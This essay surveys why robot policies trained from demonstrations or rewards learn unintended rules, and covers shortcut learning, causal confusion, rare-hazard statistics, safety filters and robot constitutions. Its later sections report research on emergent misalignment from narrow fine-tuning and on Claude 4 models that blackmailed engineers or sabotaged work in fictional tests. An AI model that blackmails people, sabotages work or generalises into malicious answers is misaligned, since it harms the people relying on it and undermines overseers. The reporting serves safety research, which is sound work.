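In the research project ENPIRE, coding agents improve policies by repeatedly running them on a fleet of eight real robots, with success rates of up to 99% on difficult tasks, according to The Decoder. People still give feedback at the start, while the agent sets up safety limits, an automatic reset and a success check. Mirchandani and colleagues had a lot of trouble with these parts in their sock experiment, so the remaining human work may be short but is not trivial.

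Agents may be less useful in an ordinary factory. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of trials in which an agent made industrial robot engineers more productive only on a highly repetitive task. The engineers delegated everything to it, even adding a comma, and it drifted away from correct solutions during long conversations. The engineers also needed to see how the robot moved, which did not suit an agent designed for text. Results improved between the two days, so inexperience probably explains some of the weak results.

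### Language models at the controls

A general language model can also control a robot without a policy trained for the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

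The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, or walking to a goal without disturbing the packages on the way, which every model could do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

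The models did worst at ordinary housework. Across 90 attempts in total, they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. A language model can identify where dirty plates go and which abacus bead to move, but it has had little practice at controlling fingers around a plate.

Some of the missing skill can come from ready-made tools. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) compares models that command a simulated robot's fingertips directly with models that can call tools for actions such as pouring or picking up an object. With the tools, three of the models spent 32% to 45% less time between the robot's commands. The tools encode how to move, so the model mostly has to decide which one to use and when.

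Even without a demonstrator, someone has to define success. Artificial Analysis counts a pot of filter coffee as a success if at least 150 millilitres of water passes through the dripper and no more than 5% spills. For watering plants, every pot must get at least 60 millilitres, and up to 20% may spill. A robot could pass the plant test after pouring a fifth of the water onto a wooden floor.

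## Whether examples settle what the designer meant

A test of whether a robot has watered the plants can omit the requirement to keep the wooden floor dry. Labelled examples can also fail to settle what the designer meant, even when every label is correct, because more than one rule may fit them all.

Suppose an operator teaches a robot to shelve parcels by recording examples for a week. Parcels with a fragile symbol go on the low shelf and the rest go on the high one. That week, all the fragile parcels happen to come from a glassmaker that uses white boxes, and all the others arrive in brown ones.

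| Parcel | Operator's label | Rule A: low if it has the symbol | Rule B: low if it is white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with symbol | Low | Low | Low |
| Brown, no symbol | High | High | High |
| Brown, with symbol | None recorded | Low | High |

Both rules have zero loss on every training recording and score 100% on the test recordings, which the engineers kept back from the same week. The engineers will find out which rule the robot learned when it first handles a brown box of wine glasses.

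More than two rules can match the labels. Suppose the robot also senses whether a parcel is heavy, and all the fragile parcels were light and all the others heavy. Three yes-or-no readings distinguish eight kinds of parcel, and the recordings contain only two of them. A rule can label each of the other six either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules match every recorded label. A thousand more recordings of the same two kinds would eliminate none of these rules, but one recording of a new kind would eliminate half. Inferred rewards can be ambiguous in the same way, as the example of the wet patch in the dark aisle showed.

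All 64 rules fit the labels, so something else must determine which one the network learns. It may be the network's design, its pretraining or chance. Colour fills most of the image and the symbol is a few centimetres wide, so the network has a good chance of learning the colour rule.

### Reading an effect as a cause

Some misleading clues come from the expert's own actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two policies that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, but the other brakes only when the light is on, which happens only after it brakes. It has learned to treat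 an effect of braking as its cause, so the extra information makes it drive worse.

To test this, the researchers trained policies on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each, the policy could also see the expert's previous action, shown in the games as a small number on the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings almost perfectly. When they acted for themselves, those that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them.

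The previous action is a good predictor of the next one because people seldom change what they are doing from one moment to the next. As with the pauses that Huang's robot copied, a driving policy that only repeats the last action can match almost every label and still never pull away from the first red light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

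The problem also arises when nobody has added the clue on purpose. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one of two policies received a record of where the car had just been.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
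| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied widely, so the true ratio could be well above or below two. Still, an engineer who chose between these policies by prediction error would have picked the worse driver. Removing the history creates another problem, because a driver needs it to tell how fast the car ahead is approaching.

Causal confusion is still a problem for robots. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard" of imitation learning and note that each known form has needed its own remedy. They wanted to add a small network to a large, fixed robot policy so that the network could learn corrections from an operator. If the large policy outputs a 10 mm movement and the operator moves 12 mm, the small network's label is the difference, +2 mm.

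Guo and colleagues prove that if the small network is shown the proposal and can represent any function of its inputs, its task has the same solutions as learning the operator's whole movement from scratch. It can work out the operator's 12 mm movement from the camera images and subtract the proposed 10 mm, which makes the large policy's skill irrelevant. A small network with only a few corrections to learn from will do this badly.

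The remedy was to withhold the large policy's proposal from the correction network. With two hours of human data, the complete method raised the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. This compares the whole method with the uncorrected policy, so it does not show how much withholding the proposal contributed. The large policy computes its proposal from the camera images, so a big enough correction network could presumably reconstruct it and bring the problem back.

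### The same score from different rules

Sometimes a misleading clue is the best predictor in the recordings, and every training run will tend to find it. In other cases several rules predict equally well, and chance determines which one a run finds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this second case underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

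Researchers trained the same image-recognition network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test photographs, the networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A network's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

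Their medical example is closer to a real deployment. Ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random numbers used for fine-tuning. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic that used such a camera could therefore get more or less accurate diagnoses depending on those random numbers.

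The cause is easiest to see in their simplest example, a formula for the spread of a disease. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is how many people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5%. No amount of care in counting the early cases would tell the two apart.

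D'Amour and colleagues did not test robot policies, but those policies contain image networks of the same general kind. If the finding holds for robot policies too, a company that retrains its robot every month may get a different rule each time. Last month's tests in a dark warehouse would then be poor evidence about how this month's policy behaves there, even if the two policies score the same on recordings.

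### What the expert knew

An expert sometimes acts on a fact that the recording does not contain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. In the demonstrations, the expert knows where the prize is and so always opens the right box. A policy trained on the recordings without this information will open each box half the time.

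The policy can do no better than guess which box holds the prize. In every recording, however, the box the expert opened held it. If the policy also learns from these recordings to predict what comes next, it will open a box at random and then predict a prize inside, because it mistakenly treats its own guess as an informed expert's choice.

The error affects later decisions if the policy has several tries. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator starts by playing machine 3 at random and wins nothing. If an expert had made that choice, the probability that machine 3 is the best would be

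(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

Before the imitator played, the probability was 1/5. So it picks a machine for no reason, loses, and becomes more confident in that machine. If it ignored its own choice and learned only from the loss, the probability would fall to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%.

In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the imitator settled on the wrong machine within 20 rounds. In the three runs with the correct calculation, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Six runs can illustrate the difference but are too few to measure it, though the arithmetic does not depend on them.

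More recordings do not help, even if they contain every possible sequence of choices and results, because the expert knew the answer in all of them. An expert who is told the answer can help by labelling the learner's own attempts. This resembles DAgger, but here the learner needs such labels even if it can predict the recorded expert perfectly, because neither a larger network nor more recordings would remove the bias.

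For a robot, the hidden fact might be which drawer holds the scissors. An operator who put them there opens the right drawer every time, so the recordings never show anyone closing an empty drawer and trying the next one. The problem disappears if the camera can see a label on the drawer. The authors write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

### Narrow examples with broad effects

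Training on examples of one task can also change how a model behaves on others. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The insecure code fits at least two rules. One is to write code with security holes when asked for code of this kind, and the other is to harm the person asking. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the original researchers also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. Both models were trained to copy the same code, so the code alone cannot explain what they learned.

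In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effect spreads. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and data. Each model then answered 822 unrelated prompts, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for malice. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues had measured how similar each prompt was to the training data in the model's internal signals. The less similar the prompt was, the less malicious the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73.

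This is useful because engineers can measure the distance before training. But Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which smooths out a lot of variation, so the distance probably predicts a single answer less well. They also rewrote some of the data in a different format, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer functions that return it. This cut the misbehaviour by 52.5% on average, although the content hardly changed.

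Researchers disagree about the cause. Li and colleagues reject the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona, partly because an internal pattern linked to misbehaviour in one model did not carry over to models trained on data in other formats. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of data share a small set of internal signals that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking those signals throughout training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced it. The blocking experiment is the stronger evidence, because a correlation with distance from the training data is compatible with either explanation. But both findings could be right if the shared signals have more influence on prompts close to the training data.

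In principle, a model could learn the narrow rule and fit the data just as well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such models by changing how fast training proceeded and when, but found no convincing cases with an equally low training loss and better behaviour elsewhere. The broad rule seems to be easier for training to reach.

None of these experiments involved robots. Vision-language-action models start from similar networks, so careless demonstrations of one job might affect how a robot does other jobs, but that needs testing.

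### The same failure with a correct reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a correct reward can leave the same ambiguity as labels. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, and only the coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the player still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

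The reward matched exactly what the designers wanted, whereas the score that the other robot earned with Z-shaped folds was wrong. In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, just as the symbol and the white box led to the same shelf.

A player that goes right will often run into the coin anyway, which can hide the problem. In a later experiment with the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a player trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline player. The small difference may only mean that the trained player was better at staying alive, since it ran straight past coins that were not in its way.

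Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished between colour and shape, and the network mostly went by colour. This suggests that the parcel robot could also learn to go by the wrong feature.

In another maze, the player earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When keys became plentiful, the player still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

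Rewards that come from people's judgements have the same weakness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which a reward learned from comparisons between attempts relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

Scores have one advantage over examples if the reward is still available once the robot is at work. A player that misses the coin earns nothing and can learn from that, whereas a cloned policy needs someone to notice the mistake and supply a new label. The advantage disappears if the robot stops learning when it leaves the factory, or if only the laboratory had the equipment to measure success.

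### Variety that separates the rival rules

One remedy is to collect more varied examples, which works for both labels and rewards. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the player's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the player to find them anywhere. How much variety is needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, the player kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

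Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested the reply on robots. They wanted to explain why policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of more than a million robot episodes, still generalise poorly. In one simulated test, three such policies were told to put a spoon on a towel but picked up a can of cola instead. The scene looked like those in a part of the collection where robots picked up cola, and the policies relied on the scene rather than the instruction.

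The collection combines recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues measure how much the camera position reveals about the task on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two laboratories with no tasks or camera positions in common, the value is

4 / (C + 4)

where C measures the variety within the laboratories. It is the total, in bits, of the variety of tasks and the variety of camera positions at each one. If each laboratory has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the value is 1, so a policy can ignore the instruction completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions at each laboratory, C is 8 and the value falls to a third. If the laboratories shared all their tasks and positions in equal proportions, it would be 0.

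The researchers then fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0 on a real arm. They recorded one object from one camera position and a second object from another, then tested the policy with the pairings reversed. They also tried two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions. The other used software to generate the view from the missing position for each existing image.

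| Training data | Success with reversed pairings | Reliance on camera position (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one position each | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| With a third object from both positions | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| With generated views | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Adding the third object helped, even though the demonstrations still never showed either of the first two from the other camera position. The demonstrations now included examples in which the camera moved but the correct action stayed the same. The experiment was small, but it suggests that well-chosen examples can remove a shortcut that remains after training on a million poorly arranged episodes.

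Adding variety to the examples can do harm if it is badly arranged. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success with new pairings of task and position fell to zero, because the robot could now identify the task from the camera position.

This qualifies the Tsinghua researchers' advice to record in many places with a new object in each. They trained one task at a time, so the place gave no clue about what to do. If a company recorded towel folding in 30 kitchens and dishwashing in 30 others, its examples would be varied, but its robot might wash dishes when it should fold towels because the kitchen resembled those used for dishwashing.

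### Asking where the rules disagree

An engineer can also search for examples that would distinguish between the rules. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, so each subset gives a policy based on a different guess about what the expert attends to. Their method then selects the situations where these policies disagree most, and the expert says what to do in them. For the parcel robot, it would select a brown box with a symbol rather than another white box.

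On two simulated control tasks, this method did better than DAgger with far fewer questions. To match it, DAgger needed hundreds of answers on one task and tens of thousands on the other. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, too many to test one by one, so the method estimates each input's importance separately.

Asking the expert did not help on the Atari games. Letting the policies play and comparing their total scores did, and in two of the three games this brought them level with policies that had never seen the misleading number. De Haan and colleagues think that agreeing with the expert was an imperfect guide to doing well. A few scores can therefore show which rule is right when more labels do not, which is a reason to use both.

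If nobody can question the expert, engineers can sometimes vary the starting conditions instead. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues do this in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) to identify inputs that merely coincide with the expert's actions, and then hide those inputs from the policy. They prove that under certain assumptions the method never hides an input the expert used. They demonstrate it on two simple systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a jointed arm.

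An easier way to look for disagreement is to train the same policy several times and compare the copies. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed enough for this to be informative, but Langosco and colleagues found that their players misbehaved in the same way in every training run. If ten copies had all learned to go by colour, they would all choose the high shelf for a brown box of glasses, so comparing them would not prompt a question.

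### Adding reasons to examples

An operator could also give the robot a reason, such as that the box goes on the low shelf because it contains glass. Most of the evidence that giving reasons helps comes from language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional tests that gave them a motive.

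The company first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated sets of responses in which the assistant was more likely to also explain its values. Training on the best of these sets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

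In another set of conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests. The model also behaved better in a broader assessment, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one kind of test.

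The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. The better responses may also have been clearer and more consistent, and the most important step in producing the advice was a final rewrite to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave. Without that rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%. The improvement is still too large to dismiss, and the security-course experiment supports the same conclusion, because a new explanation changed what the model learned from identical code.

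Written reasons leave some matters open too. When Anthropic tested models on conflicts between valid principles, in many cases they resolved the same conflict differently. Anthropic suggests that unclear specifications produce inconsistent training signals. "Protect fragile goods" and "keep the aisle clear" are both good reasons, but neither settles where to put a crate of glasses when the low shelf is full.

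Robots could similarly learn from reasons, because vision-language-action models already receive text with each recording. The operator who wore the SuperSuit frame described each step aloud, and could also have explained why it was done. A reason can also supply hidden information, such as which parcels contain glass. But a robot that learned to associate the word "glass" with slow movements in one warehouse might still fail to recognise glass in another. The language-model results also do not show whether explanations would affect how a robot moves its arm.

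### What exact labels specify

If the expert labelled every situation the robot could sense, only one rule would fit the examples, but that is feasible only for a robot as simple as OBELIX.

With a smaller set of labels, the guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning applies only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. In a factory where nothing changes, that may be all the designer needs. The guarantee does not cover brown boxes with a fragile symbol if there were none when the expert recorded the demonstrations.

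Exact labels therefore specify exactly what the robot should do only in the situations they cover. In other situations, its behaviour depends on which of the rules that fit the labels training happens to produce. The same problem arises with a correct reward when the training situations are too narrow. More labels settle which rule the designer meant only if they cover situations where the rules give different answers, so someone has to think of the rival rules first.

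Checking for a rule takes much less work than thinking of it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests that change one feature of an input to see whether the output changes when it should not. For the parcel robot, an engineer could put the same glasses in a white box and a brown one, each with and without the symbol. These four trials would show whether the robot goes by colour, which no number of recordings from the first week could do.

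## What safe behaviour requires beyond good examples

Demonstrations and tests are hardest to get for situations where a mistake would hurt someone. An engineer can safely test a parcel robot with four boxes of glasses, but nobody can run the equivalent trials with a kitchen robot, a pan of hot oil and a real toddler, or record how an expert responds when the toddler reaches for the pan.

Demonstrations also seldom show what the robot must never do. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot cleaning a kitchen, which should know without being told not to mix bleach with ammonia. Ten thousand recordings in which nobody mixes them don't teach this rule, because the recordings would look the same if mixing were harmless but unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues add that researchers mostly collect and release recordings of successes,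 and that recording dangerous situations may endanger people.

### How long it takes to record a rare hazard

Suppose a hazard arises in a fraction q of episodes, independently of what happened in the others. The chance that n episodes all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of recording it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q. A hazard that arises once in 10,000 episodes therefore takes about 30,000 episodes to record.

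BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) contains about 500 hours of recordings of people teleoperating a humanoid robot to do household tasks, such as sweeping floors and restocking fridges, in homes in Southeast Asia. Its 23,000 episodes average 78 seconds each. At that length, 30,000 episodes would take roughly 650 hours to record. *HIW500* has a 10% chance of containing no examples of the hazard.

At 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, 650 hours of teleoperation would cost 325,000 to 650,000 yuan, which a robot company can afford. But one recording of a hazard is not enough to learn from. Cowling's robot arm needed about 100 demonstrations to pick up a ball reliably, and getting 100 recordings of this hazard would take about a million episodes, or 22,000 hours. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would also not be very rare in use, because a thousand robots that each did 100 tasks a day would meet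 it ten times a day.

*AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes a larger collection, with 1,184,259 episodes in 5,025 hours. Its episodes average only 15 seconds, so the fair comparison is by the hour. A hazard that arises once in 10,000 household episodes arises about once in 217 hours, so 5,025 hours would include about 23 cases. However, the collection contains only successful episodes, so any case that ended in failure is missing. Two of its five sites also supplied 91% of the episodes, which matters because hazards are not independent from one episode to the next. If the hazard is a toddler, for example, it is present every day in some homes, but another thousand hours in a home without one would add no cases.

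The same arithmetic applies to testing. If a robot fails in a fraction q of trials or more, it has at most a 5% chance of getting through 3/q trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, an engineer needs about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure. A single failure raises the required total to about 47,000, and retraining the policy restarts the count, because the new version may have learned a different rule. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) concludes that testing alone is not enough for very high confidence in a system, which also requires a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation. Engineers do not have that understanding of large neural networks.

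### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which Vika announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (2018). ICLR's workshop description, *Safe Machine Learning*, adopts this division and explains the terms. Specification means defining the system's purpose, robustness means designing it to withstand disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during use.

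Examples mostly help with specification. Recordings of someone carrying hot soup show how fast and how high the designer wants it carried, but not why. They help with robustness only against disturbances that occur in the recordings, such as someone bumping the operator's elbow. They do little for assurance, because a policy can match recordings that were left out of its training and still act badly.

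Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) gave a precise test for distinguishing robustness problems from specification problems. They built small simulated worlds, each with a performance measure hidden from the agent. The problem is one of specification if the agent's reward differs from the hidden measure, and one of robustness if the two match but the agent still does badly. A real kitchen has no such measure, so someone has to state what counts as harm before anyone can check whether the robot avoids it.

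### Inventing the accidents

Engineers can create examples of accidents without endangering anyone by altering recordings of safe behaviour. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy for the self-driving car company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous human driving. The policy received a view from above, with other road users drawn as boxes, and predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. When it was trained only to copy the drivers, the policy sometimes got stuck in simulation behind a parked car or hit it.

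The recordings contained no collisions, so Bansal and colleagues altered some stretches of driving. In the middle of each stretch, they moved the car by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Like ALVINN's shifted images, these paths showed how to recover. Some ran into other cars or off the road, and the researchers kept those on purpose.

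They then added a penalty for collisions. The network outputs a probability, B(x, y), that the car will cover each small square of ground at a given moment. Obj(x, y) is 1 where another road user is and 0 elsewhere. In a view W squares wide and H squares high, the collision loss is

(1/WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

If the network gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten squares occupied by a parked van, those squares add 9 to the sum. A similar loss penalises leaving the road. On ordinary recordings both losses soon fall close to zero, because the drivers hit nothing and the network has learned to follow them. The altered recordings still provide collisions to learn from. To avoid teaching the network to copy those collisions, the full method dropped the imitation losses in a random half of the examples and kept the collision and off-road losses.

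In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the full method hit it in 10% of cases and every other version hit it in about half. Some encounters began at speeds that left too little time to steer round it. In 20 tests that started with the car out of position before a bend, plain imitation never recovered, imitation with the altered recordings recovered in half, and the full method recovered every time. But behind a slow car, the full method twice tried to get past and grazed the edge of the road. Plain imitation drove worse than the full method, even though it predicted the drivers' paths more accurately on 10,000 unseen examples.

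Bansal and colleagues didn't need anyone to demonstrate a crash, but they had to specify exactly what a crash is. Their formula requires the outline of every road user and the edge of the road. It also measures harm by area, and a pedestrian covers fewer grid squares than a lorry, so hitting the pedestrian can produce a smaller loss unless someone adds a weight to correct for this.

### A penalty for coming too close

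A later Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough* by Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The researchers used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and trained the policy in simulation to make this sum as large as possible:

expected total reward + λ × average of log π(a | s)

The second term is behaviour cloning, and λ sets its weight. The policy is guided by the recordings in familiar situations and depends mainly on the reward in unfamiliar ones. The reward depends only on the car's distance from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. It is 0 while the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and at least a metre inside the edge. It falls to −0.6 when the car is 0.4 metres from another vehicle, and to −1 when the car reaches the edge.

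The table shows how often the car hit something or left the road in ten-second simulated drives, for policies trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings. The last column compares the distance the car covered with the human driver's, over all drives.

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of drives | Failures, all drives | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
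| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Reward and imitation | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest drives, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all drives, practised imitation failed slightly less often than the combined policy, but the difference is within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less distance, which may explain some of its safety.

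Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each policy. The combined policy strayed into another lane or merged badly in 7 of its failures, and the imitator did so in none. The reward has no term for lanes. The sample is small, but it suggests that the combined policy lost some of the drivers' habits while improving on the distances that the reward specified. Another 15 of the combined policy's failures, compared with 6 of the imitator's, were collisions in which the other car was replaying a recording and could not react, so the comparison may understate how safely the combined policy drove.

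### Overriding unsafe actions

A penalty in training makes a bad action less likely but doesn't rule it out. A safety filter checks each action while the robot operates and replaces any that would take the robot out of a safe set, the situations from which it can still avoid harm.

Take a delivery robot heading for a wall. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate b, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If d is its distance from the wall, the safe set is every situation in which

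d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0

At 2 metres per second, with b = 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. Suppose it has 1.05 metres left. If the policy drives on for another tenth of a second, the robot will have 0.85 metres left and still need 1, so the filter brakes instead. After a tenth of a second of braking, the robot has 0.86 metres left and needs only 0.81.

The filter needs no examples, and it works even if the policy is bad. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers have used similar methods on self-driving cars, drones, four-legged robots and space robots. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that control theory has given aircraft a guaranteed, extremely low chance of failure, but that modern machine learning has no equivalent guarantee.

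But the guarantee depends on accurate figures. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, and a filter set for a dry floor will act too late. Halpern, Barrett and colleagues (2024) write that any such guarantee requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a safety specification, and a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. An expert no longer has to label the right action in every situation, but must correctly describe the floor, the brakes and what counts as harm.

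Someone also has to choose the replacement action. Braking is the right action near a wall, but in one of Lu and colleagues' simulations, a car driven by the policy trained on reward alone slowed down in the middle of a junction, and another car hit it from behind.

Many household hazards cannot be described by distances and speeds alone. A plate of peanuts has the same position and weight whether or not the guest is allergic. Sinha and colleagues call avoiding such hazards semantic safety, and think that listing all the constraints it involves is infeasible. Some researchers therefore use learned models as filters, which can recognise more kinds of danger but also depend on the examples they learned from. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its reasoning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. However, Google DeepMind's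 *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its feature for detecting people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The industrial rules are stricter. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* explains that the February 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robot safety, includes requirements for limiting force and monitoring the robot's speed and distance from people. The standard now treats working alongside people as a property of the application, not the machine, so an arm acceptable for packing towels may need new limits for packing knives.

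A robot can also stop and ask for help when it is unsure. To do this, it must recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity is hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet. A robot that asks too often overwhelms the people helping it.

### Rules in plain language

Designers can also write rules that refer to meaning. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'* describes an early example, the hand-written constitution of Google's AutoRT, a system for collecting robot data. The constitution instructed a language model to avoid tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. These rules are sensible while collecting data, but they would prevent a robot from doing most cooking.

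To write finer rules, someone has to think of the hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used AI models for much of this work. Given a harmless photograph of a home or office, one model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The first model then wrote roles for the robot, instructions for each role, and rules against the harmful instructions. Using the chainsaw to cut off a table leg may suit a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table. The researchers also generated cases from hospital injury reports. The resulting collection, the ASIMOV benchmark, therefore covers situations too dangerous to stage.

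The best combination of model and constitution agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time. Having a model automatically amend one generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. Disagreement on about one question in six would be alarming in a working robot, but the questions concentrate on borderline cases, which are rarer in ordinary work. People labelled only 1,140 of the benchmark's 2.9 million instructions, so most of the knowledge came from the models that wrote the instructions.

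The second version of the benchmark tests whether models respect the limits of a particular robot's body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that when models had to consider those limits together with physics and an image, every model violated at least 30% of the constraints. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots.

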